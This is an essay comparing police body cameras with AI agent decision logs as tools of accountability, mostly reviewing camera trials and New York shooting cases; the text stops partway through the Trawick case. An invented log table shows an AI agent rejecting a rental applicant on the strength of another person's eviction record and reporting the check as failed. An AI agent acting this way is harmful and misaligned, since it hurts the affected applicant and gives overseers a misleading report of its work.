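# Police body cameras and AI decision logs: what recording did for accountability

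## What the cameras were meant to do and what an AI log is

A body-worn camera clips to a police officer's uniform and records video and sound of the officer's encounters with the public. US police departments began buying the cameras in the early 2010s, and most now have them. Bereaved families, civil rights groups, police chiefs and the federal government supported the cameras because they expected recording to make the police more accountable. Accountability here means that an outsider can learn what the recorded party did, judge it and impose a consequence.

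People now have a similar hope for records of what AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software or on the web. The software around it usually keeps a decision log, an automatic record of what the system received, produced and did, with times and versions. There is still little experience with these logs, while police cameras have been through more than ten years of trials, laws and lawsuits.

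### How US police came to wear cameras

Police body cameras were already spreading before the event that made them famous. About 32 percent of local police departments gave them to at least some officers in 2013, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Local Police Departments, 2013* (2015). Another 2013 survey, reported in *Implementing a Body-Worn Camera Program* (Miller and Toliver, 2014), suggests a lower share. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a research organization for police leaders, wrote to 500 departments, and more than three quarters of the 254 that replied had no cameras. Nearly a third of the departments with cameras had no written policy for them. *Police Body-Mounted Cameras* (Stanley, 2013) set out the position of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that October, shortly after Judge Shira Scheindlin had ordered New York's police to test the cameras.

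In August 2014 a police officer, Darren Wilson, shot and killed 18-year-old Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Accounts of the shooting conflicted, and no body camera had recorded it. When a grand jury declined to indict Wilson that November, Brown's parents asked supporters to join a campaign for a camera on every officer working the streets, in a statement that the Associated Press carried. They wanted the cameras to provide evidence. Van Brunt (2014), in *Mike Brown's Law is a start, but police body-cams are no panacea*, quotes their attorney hoping to end "this game of witnesses, mirrors and secret grand jury proceedings". The family also hoped a federal camera law would prevent deaths like their son's, according to National Review's *Brown Family to Push for Federal Law Requiring Body Cameras*. Van Brunt supported the law but doubted that it would bring victims justice unless police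 rules, norms and discipline changed too.

Within days, the Obama administration asked Congress for $75 million over three years to match half of what states and cities spent, enough for about 50,000 cameras, according to the White House's *It's Not Just a Ferguson Problem, It's an American Problem* (2014). In September 2015, the Justice Department announced grants of $23.2 million for 73 agencies, according to Ballotpedia's *Police body camera use in the United States*. The administration mostly wanted to build trust. In *Remarks Following a Meeting on Strengthening Relations Between Law Enforcement and Local Communities*, Obama (2014) spoke of a "simmering distrust" between police departments and communities of color. By the following March he was calling the technology useful but "not a panacea", The Washington Times (2015) reported.

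The police executives Miller and Toliver interviewed talked about different benefits: fewer complaints, quicker resolution of complaints, and better evidence for prosecutors. The chief in Topeka, Kansas, described people who came to file a complaint, watched the video and left. *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Hyland, 2018) reports why agencies with cameras had bought them. About four in five named each of officer safety, civilian complaints, the quality of evidence and the agency's own legal liability. Slightly fewer, 74 percent, named accountability. Only 34 percent named reducing the use of force, though 63 percent of the largest local departments did.

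Civil rights groups gave body cameras conditional support. In May 2015, more than thirty organizations and advocates signed the principles in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Privacy, and Media Rights Groups Release Principles for Law Enforcement* (2015). They wanted footage of any use of force to be available to the press and public on request, and warned that without safeguards the cameras could intensify surveillance of communities of color. Malkia Cyril of the Center for Media Justice objected more bluntly that the cameras "don't watch the police; they watch the community being policed" (reprinted in International Business Times).

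Adoption outpaced both this argument and the research. An earlier review cited in *Research on body-worn cameras* (Lum, Stoltz and colleagues, 2019) found only five completed evaluations as of September 2013. By 2016, 47 percent of US police agencies had cameras. In the 2025 survey reported in *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026), 91.6 percent of the 699 agencies that answered had them. That figure is probably somewhat high, since only 28 percent of the agencies approached replied and those with cameras had more reason to. Purchases jumped in 2015–2016, after Brown's death, and again in 2020–2022, after a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd in 2020.

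### Four promises

These supporters were asking for at least four different things, and a camera program can deliver one of them while failing at the others.

The most ambitious hope was that cameras would deter misconduct. In theory, both officers and civilians behave better when they know a camera is running. For officers, though, the deterrent is only as strong as the chance that someone with power over them will watch the footage. If nobody watches it, the cameras will do little to deter officers once they realize this.

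Settling disputed accounts depends less on human nature. A recording must exist, cover the moment in question and reach the people in dispute. The chiefs in Miller and Toliver's interviews said that footage usually backed the officer. That may well be true of the cases they remembered, but they chose the examples. The civil rights coalition cautioned that video gives a partial and sometimes misleading view of an event.

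Cameras were also supposed to make discipline possible. In Phoenix, a complaint led the department to review an officer's footage from earlier shifts. It found repeated threats and verbal abuse and fired him. In Daytona Beach, Florida, an officer's camera went blank during an encounter, and about a week later a replacement camera went blank just before he arrested a woman. A forensic check showed that he had pressed the power button, and he resigned the next day. Both departments investigated and had the authority to act on what they found.

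Finally, footage was meant to inform the public. PERF's director, Chuck Wexler, wrote in 2014 that a department that deploys cameras is declaring its officers' actions a matter of public record, and that it should release footage on request with limited exceptions. This promise is separate from discipline, because a department can punish an officer over a video that no outsider sees, or publish a video without punishing anyone.

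### The life of one recording

Suppose a traffic stop goes badly and the driver wants to complain. The police department makes most of the decisions that determine whether footage will help.

The officer starts the recording by pressing a button. Department policy, and in some states a statute, says when the officer must press it. Stanley thought this was the most important rule, because an officer with free choice could "edit on the fly". The ACLU at first wanted officers to record every encounter with the public. In 2015 it narrowed that to calls for service and law enforcement or investigative encounters, out of concern for victims and witnesses. PERF recommended much the same and said officers should have to explain any missing recording, on camera or in writing. By 2016, 93 percent of agencies with rules on what to record required recording at traffic stops, but Stanley cites researchers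 who had found compliance rates as low as 30 percent. Most cameras now keep a rolling buffer that saves some video from before the button press, but only eight agencies in Henry and colleagues' survey had cameras that start automatically on a preset trigger.

At the end of the shift, the officer uploads the video. PERF advised that after a shooting or a death in custody, a supervisor should take the camera and upload the video instead. The officer also labels the file by type of incident, as 87 percent of agencies require. The label usually determines how long the file is kept and whether an investigator can find it. If the officer labels our driver's stop as routine, a short retention period begins.

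Nearly three quarters of agencies with cameras keep their footage on a vendor's cloud servers. PERF told departments to state in their vendor contracts that the police own the video and control its use. Stanley wanted encryption that would stop the vendor from viewing the video, and an unalterable log of everyone who opened a file.

In 2016, 88 percent of agencies let the chief watch footage without filing a formal request, 60 percent let the officer who recorded it, 35 percent let internal affairs investigators and 20 percent let the district attorney. The main dispute is over the officer's access. PERF argued that stress distorts memory, so an officer should see the video before making a statement. The civil rights coalition answered that an officer who has seen the video will fit the report to it, so the report will no longer be independent evidence of what the officer perceived. Opinion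 has moved toward the coalition's position. The share of departments that let officers watch first fell from an estimated 92 percent in 2019 to 56 percent within five years, according to the R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*.

People outside the police department have to request footage. Prosecutors usually get it through a shared cloud system or on a disc or USB drive. Stanley proposed giving the driver a right to see and copy the recording for as long as the police kept it, and the coalition wanted timely access for complainants, criminal defendants and the families of the dead. In practice, the driver's access depends on state law and department policy.

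State open-records laws govern the public release of footage. Most of these laws predate the cameras, and they typically exempt evidence in an open investigation. Someone must also blur faces and mute names, which 41 percent of agencies estimated takes one to two hours for a 30-minute stop with two cameras. The department normally makes the first decision about release, and a requester who disagrees may have to go to court. Eric Umansky, a journalist at ProPublica, told Brangham and Cuevas of PBS NewsHour in 2023 that police had kept control over when footage comes out, who gets it and how much of it they see.

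Finally, the department deletes the footage. State law often sets the minimum time that departments must keep evidence, but they have more freedom with footage they class as non-evidentiary. Among the departments PERF consulted, the most common retention period for such footage was 60 to 90 days. Fort Collins, Colorado, deleted video after seven days if it showed no contact with a citizen, while Albuquerque kept all video for a year. A driver who takes four months to find a lawyer may therefore find that the footage has already been deleted.

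### The record an AI agent leaves

A decision log is a series of entries, mostly text, that software writes as an AI agent works. In the invented example below, an apartment rental company uses an AI agent to screen applicants.

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Instruction | An employee asks the agent (model version 3.1) to screen application 4471 and reject it if the applicant has an eviction judgment. |
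| 09:14:09 | Tool call | The agent sends the name "Anna Reed" and a city to a court-records search. |
| 09:14:11 | Result | The search returns one judgment, against an Anna Reed whose date of birth differs from the applicant's. |
| 09:14:30 | Action | The agent emails the applicant a rejection and closes the file. |
| 09:14:33 | Final report | The agent informs the employee that application 4471 failed the eviction check. |

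A tool call is a request the agent sends to another program. The final report looks fine by itself, and only someone who compares the search result with the application form would see the mistake. Real logs can run to thousands of entries, and some include the text the model wrote while working out its next step. A transcript is the most detailed kind of log and contains the full text of the run.

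Up to three parties may hold copies of the log. The provider, which develops the model, often runs it on its own servers, so the text going into and out of the model passes through them. The deployer, here the rental company, can store the log on its own systems. The user, here the employee, has the final report and may have the rest on screen. A deployer that runs a downloadable model on its own machines doesn't have to send the provider anything. The provider and deployer choose what to log and how long to keep it, so they control activation and retention much as a police department does.

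Anna Reed has an email. She is the affected person, meaning the system made a decision about her but she never used it. An affected person usually holds no part of the log, and neither does a regulator or the public unless a holder shares it or a law requires its release. Reed is in one way worse off than the driver, who was present at the encounter. An ACLU attorney pointed out at PERF's 2013 conference that bystanders' phones and security cameras also often capture police encounters. Nobody else recorded the court-records search, and Reed has no reason to suspect that it went wrong.

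### What two kinds of study can show

Much of the evidence on cameras comes from randomized trials and before-and-after comparisons. In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets a camera. In 2012, the police department in Rialto, California, randomly assigned cameras across 988 shifts over a year. With enough shifts, chance evens out everything else, such as the weather, the neighborhood and the officers' tempers, so a difference between shifts with and without cameras is evidence of the cameras' effect. A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate that effect from other changes. Rialto's often-repeated 88 percent fall in complaints compares the year before the cameras with the year after, so it may also reflect anything else that changed in the town or the department.

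In the Rialto trial, an officer could work with a camera on Monday and without one on Tuesday. Habits may carry over between shifts, which would shrink the measured difference. Lum and colleagues counted 14 randomized experiments on officer behavior by mid-2018. They found that many of the stronger studies had such contamination or lost participants, but still judged the findings fairly believable. Serious force is also rare, so a small trial can easily miss a real effect on it.

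Complaints might fall because officers behave better, because civilians do, or because people see the video and decide not to pursue a complaint, as in Topeka. A complaint total does not show which of these happened. A trial that gives cameras to half the officers in one department also cannot test a rule that covers all of them, such as who may see the footage or when the city must publish it. Trials therefore provide evidence mostly about deterrence, and much less about discipline or public information.

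A staggered rollout fills part of that gap. Departments adopt cameras in different years, so researchers can compare early adopters with places that have not adopted them yet. If complaints fall from 100 to 80 in a city that buys cameras, and from 100 to 90 over the same period in a similar city that does not, the estimated effect is a drop of 10, because complaints would probably have fallen by the other 10 anyway. This design can cover whole departments over many years.

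However, it assumes that the two cities would have followed the same trend without the cameras, which nobody can check directly. Researchers can look at whether the cities followed the same trend in earlier years, which helps. But adoption jumped after 2014 and 2020 amid protests, when a city might also have replaced its police chief, rewritten its rules on force or come under federal investigation. If complaints then fell, the cameras would be only one of several possible causes.

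## Randomized trials of whether recording changes police behavior

The first randomized trial of whether cameras restrain police officers suggested a large effect. A far larger trial a few years later found no detectable reduction in force or complaints. Differences in how the trials were designed and what they measured explain a good deal of the gap.

### Rialto

The first trial took place in Rialto, a Southern California city of about 100,000 people, and included all 54 frontline officers. As Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014) explain in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, a computer program decided each week which shifts would use cameras, assigning 489 shifts with cameras and 499 without over the year. On a camera shift, officers had to record every encounter with the public, except sexual assaults of minors and dealings with informants, and they told people the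 camera was on. The researchers counted incidents in which officers went beyond a basic hold and used pepper spray, a baton, a Taser, a police dog or a gun.

In Rialto, officers used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them. This result is promising but fragile, since it rests on only 25 incidents. The rate without cameras was 2.08 times the rate with them, with a 95 percent interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.91 to 4.78. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the interval just includes no effect. A second calculation, which used force per 1,000 contacts with the public, was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland's 2020 correction to the results table did not change these findings.

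The trial's famous 88 percent fall in complaints is weak evidence that cameras reduce them. Complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 in the trial year. Two of those three came from shifts with cameras and one from a shift without. With so few complaints, the randomized comparison provides almost no evidence about the cameras' effect on them. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program evaluations, records no significant difference in complaints between shifts with and without cameras.

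Force also fell on both kinds of shift. Rialto's officers had used force roughly 60 to 70 times a year before the trial. Shifts without cameras made up half of the trial year, so at the earlier rate there would have been more than 30 incidents on those shifts, but there were 17. Ariel and colleagues think that officers learned restraint while wearing cameras and kept it up on shifts without them. That may be right, but it again rests on a before-and-after comparison. The police chief managed the experiment himself, and the researchers concede that a camera program may work differently where the person in charge has less influence.

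The deeper weakness is that the same 54 officers worked shifts both with and without cameras. The analysis treats the 988 shifts as separate observations, although one short-tempered officer could account for several incidents. If officers carried their habits from camera days over to other days, the true effect would be larger than the halving the trial measured. But if an officer held back on camera on Tuesday and then used force against the same man off camera on Wednesday, the trial would overstate the effect. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of interference can bias the estimate in either direction.

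Rialto's police were also watched unusually closely. The research team had full access to the videos, and officers routinely reviewed their own. If deterrence depends on someone seeing the footage, cameras had close to their best chance of working in Rialto.

### Ten more sites and the question of activation

Ariel and a larger group of researchers then ran similar shift-by-shift trials at ten more sites, which they kept anonymous. The sites had between 22 and 870 officers. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019), which summarizes this work, reports that use of force rose at some sites and fell at others.

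As in Rialto, complaints in the larger group of trials fell clearly from before the trials to during them, with no detectable difference between shifts with and without cameras. *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) proposes that cameras change the conduct of the whole department, including officers who aren't wearing one. This hypothesis is reasonable, but these trials can't test it. If the effect spreads to everyone, the randomized groups won't differ, which leaves only the before-and-after comparison, with its usual problems.

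The mixed results on force led the researchers to examine when officers turned their cameras on. The protocol gave officers no discretion over when to record, but some commanders restored it, sometimes to a large degree. When the researchers sorted the ten sites by how much discretion officers actually had, camera use tended to be associated with more force where officers chose when to record. This finding is probably the most cited reason for strict activation rules.

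The researchers randomly assigned cameras to shifts within each site, but whether a site had strict activation depended on its commanders, or on officers who ignored the protocol. A department where officers disregard instructions about cameras may also have weak supervision, reluctant officers or a rougher city to police, and any of these might change how officers respond to wearing a camera. The researchers also sorted the sites by what happened during the trial. If tense shifts led officers to depart from the protocol, the violence would partly explain why officers used their discretion.

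The largest review of the field, Lum, Koper and colleagues' *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Campbell Collaboration, 2020), provides more evidence. It graded each study by how much discretion the department's policy allowed. On average, force was 22 percent higher with cameras in the eight studies with high discretion and 16 percent lower in the twelve with little or none. Neither average is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the trend across the grades is. However, the middle grade, with only two studies, shows a 59 percent fall, so force did not fall steadily as policies became stricter. The review also includes the same ten sites, so it isn't independent confirmation.

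The reviewers found no such trend for complaints, arrests or assaults on officers, which gives the discretion hypothesis some support. If high-discretion departments were worse at everything, we might expect the same pattern in those outcomes. A convincing test would randomly assign the activation rule, for example by giving half the officers in one department cameras that start automatically. Yokum and his coauthors wrote in 2019 that the question would have to wait for further experiments.

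### Washington, DC

Washington's police ran a trial with forty times as many officers as Rialto's. A local law required the department to give all its officers cameras by the end of 2016. It couldn't do so at once, so the researchers randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 eligible patrol and station officers, and the other 1,035 worked without them until that December. In most districts, the researchers first paired officers similar in sex, race, length of service and past use of force, then gave a camera to one of each pair (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock 2019, *Supplementary Materials*). No officer alternated between the two groups.

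The department required officers to start recording as soon as they received a call, or at the start of any action they initiated themselves. Officers assigned cameras uploaded about 660 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, some of whom had obtained a camera anyway. The analysis kept all officers in their randomly assigned groups, so it measured the effect of issuing a camera to an officer, which is what a city needs to know when deciding whether to buy them.

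In October 2016, before they had any outcome data, the researchers published a plan that fixed what they would measure and which formula they would use. The plan guarded against false findings, because they tracked dozens of outcomes and a few would look impressive by luck. Some alternative statistical models later produced a few significant results, which the researchers advised readers to distrust. Two teams ran the analysis separately. Two of the three researchers worked for the city, but this is less of a concern because the results did not favor the city's program.

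The main analysis covers 1,922 district officers, excluding special units, for the first 212 days after cameras arrived in each district, and converts the counts to yearly rates. Officers with cameras reported 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year than officers without (standard error 87) and drew 57 more complaints (standard error 41). The 95 percent interval for force, about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 97 fewer uses to 244 more.

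Those numbers mean little without the control group's rates, which the supplement gives. The table sets the intervals against them.

| Outcome | Rate without cameras | Estimated change | 95% interval | Interval as share of rate without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses of force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 | −12% to +30% |
| Serious force | 36 | +14 | −14 to +41 | −38% to +114% |
| All complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 | −9% to +49% |
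| Complaints upheld | 39 | +17 | −11 to +45 | −28% to +116% |
| Complaints closed for lack of facts | 48 | −8 | −35 to +19 | −73% to +40% |

(Rates are per 1,000 officers a year. The percentages treat the rate without cameras as exactly known, so they are slightly too narrow.)

The trial therefore rules out, at the usual confidence level, a fall of more than about 12 percent in reported force or 9 percent in complaints. An effect as large as Rialto's would have meant about 400 fewer uses of force per 1,000 officers, which is far outside the confidence interval. A second estimate, which adjusts for each officer's background and past record, rules out falls of more than about 4 percent in force and 7 percent in complaints.

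Yokum and colleagues call their estimates "very small", which seems too strong. The estimated increases of 9 percent in use of force and 20 percent in complaints would matter to a city if they were real. The data can't distinguish these increases from zero or rule out much larger ones. The trial is strong evidence against a large improvement, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that cameras change nothing.

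The trial also leaves the effect on serious force mostly unresolved. Serious force includes shootings, baton blows and anything that puts someone in the hospital, and the rates in the table imply only around 50 such incidents in the whole analysis. Cameras could have cut them by a third, or doubled them, and the trial might have missed it. The effect on complaints that investigators closed because they couldn't establish what happened is also mostly unresolved. Fewer of these would be a direct sign that footage settles disputed accounts. The trial estimated a decrease, but the interval is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless.

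The published article contained some slips. A later *Errata* lists five corrections, none of which changes an estimate or a conclusion.

### Whether an effect could be hiding in the Washington numbers

The researchers considered several reasons why a real effect might not show up. Some of their tests are better than others.

Spillover is the most serious candidate explanation. Officers back each other up, so an officer without a camera often works beside someone who has one. About a third of calls drew only officers without cameras, a third only officers with them, and a third both. In *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, a working-paper version of the study, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2017) took a similar figure as some support for spillover. In the 2019 article, they used it as evidence against spillover, because officers in the control group were frequently on their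 own.

We can roughly estimate the effect of spillover by assuming that a camera reduces force whenever anyone at the scene wears one, and that the three kinds of call are otherwise alike. Then half of the calls that control officers attended had a camera present, so the control group got about half the treatment. The 12 percent fall at the edge of the interval would then correspond to a true fall of about 21 percent. Spillover could therefore hide a moderate benefit, but not a 50 percent fall in force.

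The better test is the trend over time. If cameras had improved everyone's conduct, force and complaints should have dropped in both groups once the cameras arrived. Unlike in Rialto, they didn't drop in either group, which is evidence against contagious accountability, at least in Washington. This is still a before-and-after comparison, so some other change could in principle have pushed force up at the same time and canceled out a benefit.

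Body cameras may have added little in Washington because bystanders with phones and the city's many security cameras were already filming officers. To check this, the researchers looked at force at night, when fewer people are around to film. Officers with cameras used force 33 fewer times per 1,000 officers a year, against a control rate of 475. The confidence interval runs from a 34 percent fall to a 20 percent rise. The researchers hadn't planned this test in advance, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether cameras changed the use of force at night.

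Officers might also have failed to switch their cameras on. On 98 percent of days in 2016, the department had at least as many videos as it had calls attended by an officer with a camera. On the remaining days it averaged 96 percent of the expected number. Officers clearly used the cameras a lot, but they could still have missed the encounters that matter most. When several officers record the same call, the extra videos can make up in the daily total for an encounter that nobody recorded, so the totals would hardly change if an officer switched off once a month, just before hitting someone.

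The hardest problem to dismiss may be that the force figures come from officers' reports about themselves. An officer who used to skip the paperwork after a minor takedown may file it when a video exists, so reported force could rise even if actual force stayed the same or fell. Most of the estimated increase, 60 of the 74, is in less serious force, which officers can more easily leave out of their reports, although that difference too could be due to chance.

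If actual force had fallen by 20 percent while reported force rose by 9 percent, officers with cameras would have had to report a share of their force about 36 percent higher than officers without them. That is conceivable, since Ariel and his Rialto coauthors cite an earlier estimate that officers use force about twice as often as official reports suggest, with the gap widest for low-level force. The Washington researchers, however, found it implausible that unreported force had fallen a lot when reported force changed so little. The complaint data support them to some degree, because complaints come from civilians rather than officers and didn't fall either.

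The Washington researchers also suggest that the city's police department had less to improve. After an investigation found a pattern of excessive force, the department entered a reform agreement with the Justice Department in 2001, and federal oversight ended in 2008. The researchers note that results were similar across all seven police districts, which differ a good deal. But the districts share the same training, rules and chiefs, so we can't infer from this what cameras would do in an unreformed department.

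None of these tests addresses whether anyone watched the videos, and the trial's outcomes don't include how much footage supervisors viewed. An officer records around 660 videos a year at 11 minutes each, or about 120 hours of footage. For 1,189 officers, that is roughly 145,000 hours a year, enough to occupy more than 70 full-time viewers. The cameras in Washington may seldom have deterred officers, even though they nearly always recorded, because a supervisor was unlikely to see any particular video.

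### New York and the reporting of stops

New York's trial bears directly on the reporting problem. It grew out of a 2013 federal court ruling that the city's police had stopped and frisked people unconstitutionally, and researchers ran it for the court-appointed monitor overseeing reform. They randomized whole precincts, assigning cameras to twenty and leaving twenty comparable ones without them for the length of the trial. This kept officers in the same group as their usual partners, which limits the kind of spillover that was a problem in Washington's trial.

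Officers in the camera precincts filed nearly 40 percent more reports of stops than officers in the other precincts. The likelier explanation is that they had already been making stops without reporting them and didn't want to risk having an unreported stop on video, though cameras may instead have led them to stop more people. Underreporting was already a known problem in New York, and a serious one, because a court can't judge whether stops are lawful if it never learns of them.

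I think the higher totals in New York reflect more honest reporting by officers rather than more intrusive policing, and the same may be true of minor force in Washington. A recording can improve the other records an officer keeps even if no one ever plays it, a benefit that was little discussed in the original debate.

### The pooled evidence

The Campbell review covers 30 studies available by September 2019, 20 of them randomized and 10 with other comparison groups. It calculates 116 effects on 12 outcomes and pools them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Its results for the five most studied outcomes follow.

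| Outcome | Effects pooled | Average change with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 26 | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints against officers | 22 | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Assaults on officers, injuries and resistance | 15 | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |
| Arrests | 13 | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Activity that officers start themselves | 8 | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |

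The average effect on use of force is a small reduction that could easily be zero. Results also vary between studies by more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular department well. Including only the randomized trials barely changes the estimate, giving a reduction of 8.1 percent. Excluding the ten anonymous sites, about which the reviewers had little information, raises it to 12.8 percent, which is still not statistically significant. Lum and colleagues judge that at least 80 percent of the studies probably suffered from contamination between the groups, which most likely pulls the estimates toward zero. The evidence is compatible with either a modest average benefit or none.

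The review found that officers with cameras started about as much activity on their own as officers without them, which gives some reassurance to people who feared that cameras would make officers retreat from their work. The result for assaults on officers is less reassuring, because the estimate becomes a 34 percent increase when the ten anonymous sites are left out. That increase is on the edge of statistical significance and comes from only five studies. Ariel and his coauthors have suggested that officers who feel watched hesitate to take control of a situation. Officers may also report more assaults when they have video to back them up.

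Among the well-studied outcomes, only complaints fell by a statistically significant amount, and that result was barely significant. The pooled average was a fall of 16.6 percent, and the results were fairly consistent across studies. Washington's confidence interval excludes a fall that large, but it overlaps with the smaller falls within the review's interval.

Fewer complaints don't necessarily mean better conduct, because cameras can also change whether people complain. Someone who was mistreated may not complain because they expect the incident to look mild on video or worry about how their own behavior comes across. Another person may be more willing to complain because there is proof. The reviewers think cameras probably alter reporting, but they can't tell which of these effects is larger.

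Other evidence they cite narrows the possible explanations a little. In several studies, most people who had dealt with the police didn't remember whether the officer had worn a camera. People who never noticed a camera can't have behaved better because of it, but they may still hear about the video later and drop the complaint, as in Topeka. That leaves better policing and discouraged complainants as the main explanations, and they have opposite implications for accountability.

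Upheld complaints can help show whether cameras reduce misconduct or mainly deter people with weak cases from complaining. If officers commit less misconduct, investigators should uphold fewer complaints. If cameras mainly deter weak complaints, the number upheld should hold steady and make up a larger share of the total. Washington had too few upheld complaints to tell, but researchers have since tracked the outcomes of many more complaints in Chicago.

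The review also tried to test whether cameras help more in troubled departments. Five studies covered departments that had been through a federal reform process or an official review after a serious incident. Complaints fell by 38 percent in those departments and by 10 percent elsewhere. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = .086, where .05 is the usual cutoff), and many studies didn't report a department's history. But it fits the Washington researchers' suspicion that a reformed department has less to gain. Troubled departments may also have tightened supervision when they bought cameras.

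### Trials outside the United States

Most of the evidence is American, and the trials from elsewhere have mixed results. In Uruguay, the officers with cameras also read a script to the people they dealt with, while the comparison officers had neither, so any difference could come from the script. A study of traffic stops in Turkey, which CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* rates as promising, looked at what drivers thought of the police and whether they intended to comply with them, so it is evidence more about trust than about police conduct.

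The same database rates an Australian program worse, with negative effects on both use of force and complaints, meaning that both moved in the wrong direction. It rates the program as effective at increasing field interviews, in which officers stop and question people, but ineffective at increasing convictions and guilty pleas or reducing assaults on officers. As in Washington, better reporting might explain some of the apparent rise in force. It is a less plausible explanation for a rise in complaints, unless people complained more because they knew there was a recording.

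Outside policing, there is very little randomized evidence. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, a trial protocol from 2026, notes that studies of other frontline workers, such as prison staff and ambulance crews, have typically not used randomized trials. The planned trial aims to protect inspectors from passengers, so it won't show whether recording restrains the person wearing the camera.

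The most encouraging result comes from a randomized trial in the southern Brazilian state of Santa Catarina, where officers with cameras used less force and made fewer arrests. They also reported incidents more fully, so better reporting can't explain the fall in force and, if anything, would have hidden part of it. The effect was strongest in calls that had looked minor at first, where officers have the most choice about how to act.

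The cameras' effect also depended on rank. Junior officers responded more, which the researchers attributed to concern about their careers. Deterrence theory would predict this, since a junior officer has more to fear from a superior who sees the footage. Deterrence would also help explain why cameras can have a large effect in one police force and no measurable effect in another. But Brazilian police also kill far more people than Washington's do, so they had more room to improve, and one trial can't separate the two explanations.

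## New York, where the police keep the footage

New York's police started wearing cameras because a federal judge ordered them to. She expected the recordings to restrain officers and settle disputes over what they had done. But the New York Police Department (NYPD) kept custody of the footage and made most of the decisions about who could see it.

### What the judge expected and what the department wrote

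The order came out of a lawsuit over stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping people on the street and patting them down for weapons. During the 2013 trial, an expert witness for the city mentioned body cameras in passing, and Judge Shira Scheindlin thought they could be a useful remedy. She told this to Eric Umansky and Umar Farooq a decade later, when they investigated the camera program for ProPublica and The New York Times. Two months after the testimony, she ruled the city's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and ordered the pilot that became the randomized trial in forty precincts.

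Scheindlin expected three benefits from cameras. They would create an objective record of each stop as it happened. Officers and civilians who knew they were being recorded would behave more lawfully and respectfully. People who complained would feel less that it was "their word against the police". A camera can deliver the first benefit on its own if the officer turns it on, but the other two depend on who sees the video afterwards.

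More than two years after the ruling, the department hired researchers at New York University to ask residents what they wanted from the program. Residents overwhelmingly wanted transparency and disclosure. In a separate survey, officers worried that video would "show a different side of the story than what would otherwise be told".

The policy the department released in April 2017 mostly followed the officers' wishes. They could decide when to start filming, although residents had wanted them to record every interaction from the beginning. An officer who was the subject of a complaint could watch the footage before giving a statement. No footage would become public automatically, and the department would rule on requests under the state's Freedom of Information Law. Larry Byrne, who led the department's legal unit, had said in 2015 that most footage would never become public.

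### The Miguel Richards case

Five months after the policy came out, a Bronx landlord who hadn't seen his tenant Miguel Richards for weeks asked the police to check on him. Officers Mark Fleming and Redmond Murphy found Richards, who was 31, standing still in his unlit bedroom with a small folding knife in his hand. Department rules required officers to "isolate and contain" a person in crisis who posed no immediate threat, and to get a supervisor's permission before trying to subdue him. Murphy suggested shutting the door, but Fleming rejected the idea. Later Murphy said he saw something in Richards's other hand that might be a toy or a gun. A third officer stepped into the room with a Taser, and Fleming and Murphy fired 16 shots, killing Richards about 15 minutes after they had found him.

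The killing of Richards was the first by New York officers that body cameras had recorded, but they didn't capture the decisive moment clearly. Fleming said afterwards that Richards had been raising his arm. The footage is too grainy and shaky to confirm this, and Fleming's own arm was covering the camera that probably had the best view.

A week later, the department posted a video compiled from four officers' cameras. The video stopped when the officers fired. Police Commissioner James O'Neill told his force in an internal message that the officers' restraint was "nothing short of exceptional" and that releasing such footage would help show it.

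Ruth Lowenkron, a disability rights lawyer at New York Lawyers for the Public Interest, asked for all the footage. The department refused. After she appealed, it released some redacted video and said in a letter that full disclosure would invade personal privacy and could endanger someone's life or safety. Her organization sued in July 2018. The department told the court that it had blurred the video to protect Richards and his family, but his parents swore that nobody had asked them and that they wanted the public to see everything.

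Meanwhile, the department's Force Investigation Division, which reviews every police shooting, was working from the complete footage. In September 2018 its investigators concluded that the shooting was justified because Richards had a knife and an imitation gun. They also found that he "was contained and posed no immediate threat of danger" and that the officers had broken policy by acting without a supervisor's permission. They recommended disciplinary charges that could have got both men fired. O'Neill overruled them in March 2019 and docked the officers three vacation days for stopping for pizza before answering the call.

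Outsiders saw the full video only after that decision. In June 2019, a state judge ordered the department to hand it over, and Lowenkron received a DVD a month later. In the minutes the department had cut, Fleming remarks that Richards is still alive. The officers handcuff him and turn him over so roughly that his head audibly hits the floor, and more than three minutes pass before anyone gives him aid. Fleming eventually finds the suspected gun, a palm-sized plastic toy that the video never shows Richards holding.

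Secrecy explains only part of this outcome. The footage helped the department's investigators find fault with the officers, but the commissioner, who had sole power over discipline, set the finding aside. He would still have had that power if the footage had been disclosed earlier, but the public could have compared his praise for the officers with the full video while he was still deciding, when public pressure might have had some effect.

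### How delay ended the Kawaski Trawick case

In April 2019, a month after O'Neill's decision, officers killed another man in a mental health crisis, Kawaski Trawick, in his Bronx apartment. He was also holding a knife. Herbert Davis, the more experienced of the two officers, told his partner, Brendan Thompson, not to use the Taser, but Thompson fired it anyway. When Trawick rushed toward them, Davis pushed down Thompson's gun arm and told him not to shoot. Thompson fired four times, killing Trawick 112 seconds after the officers arrived.

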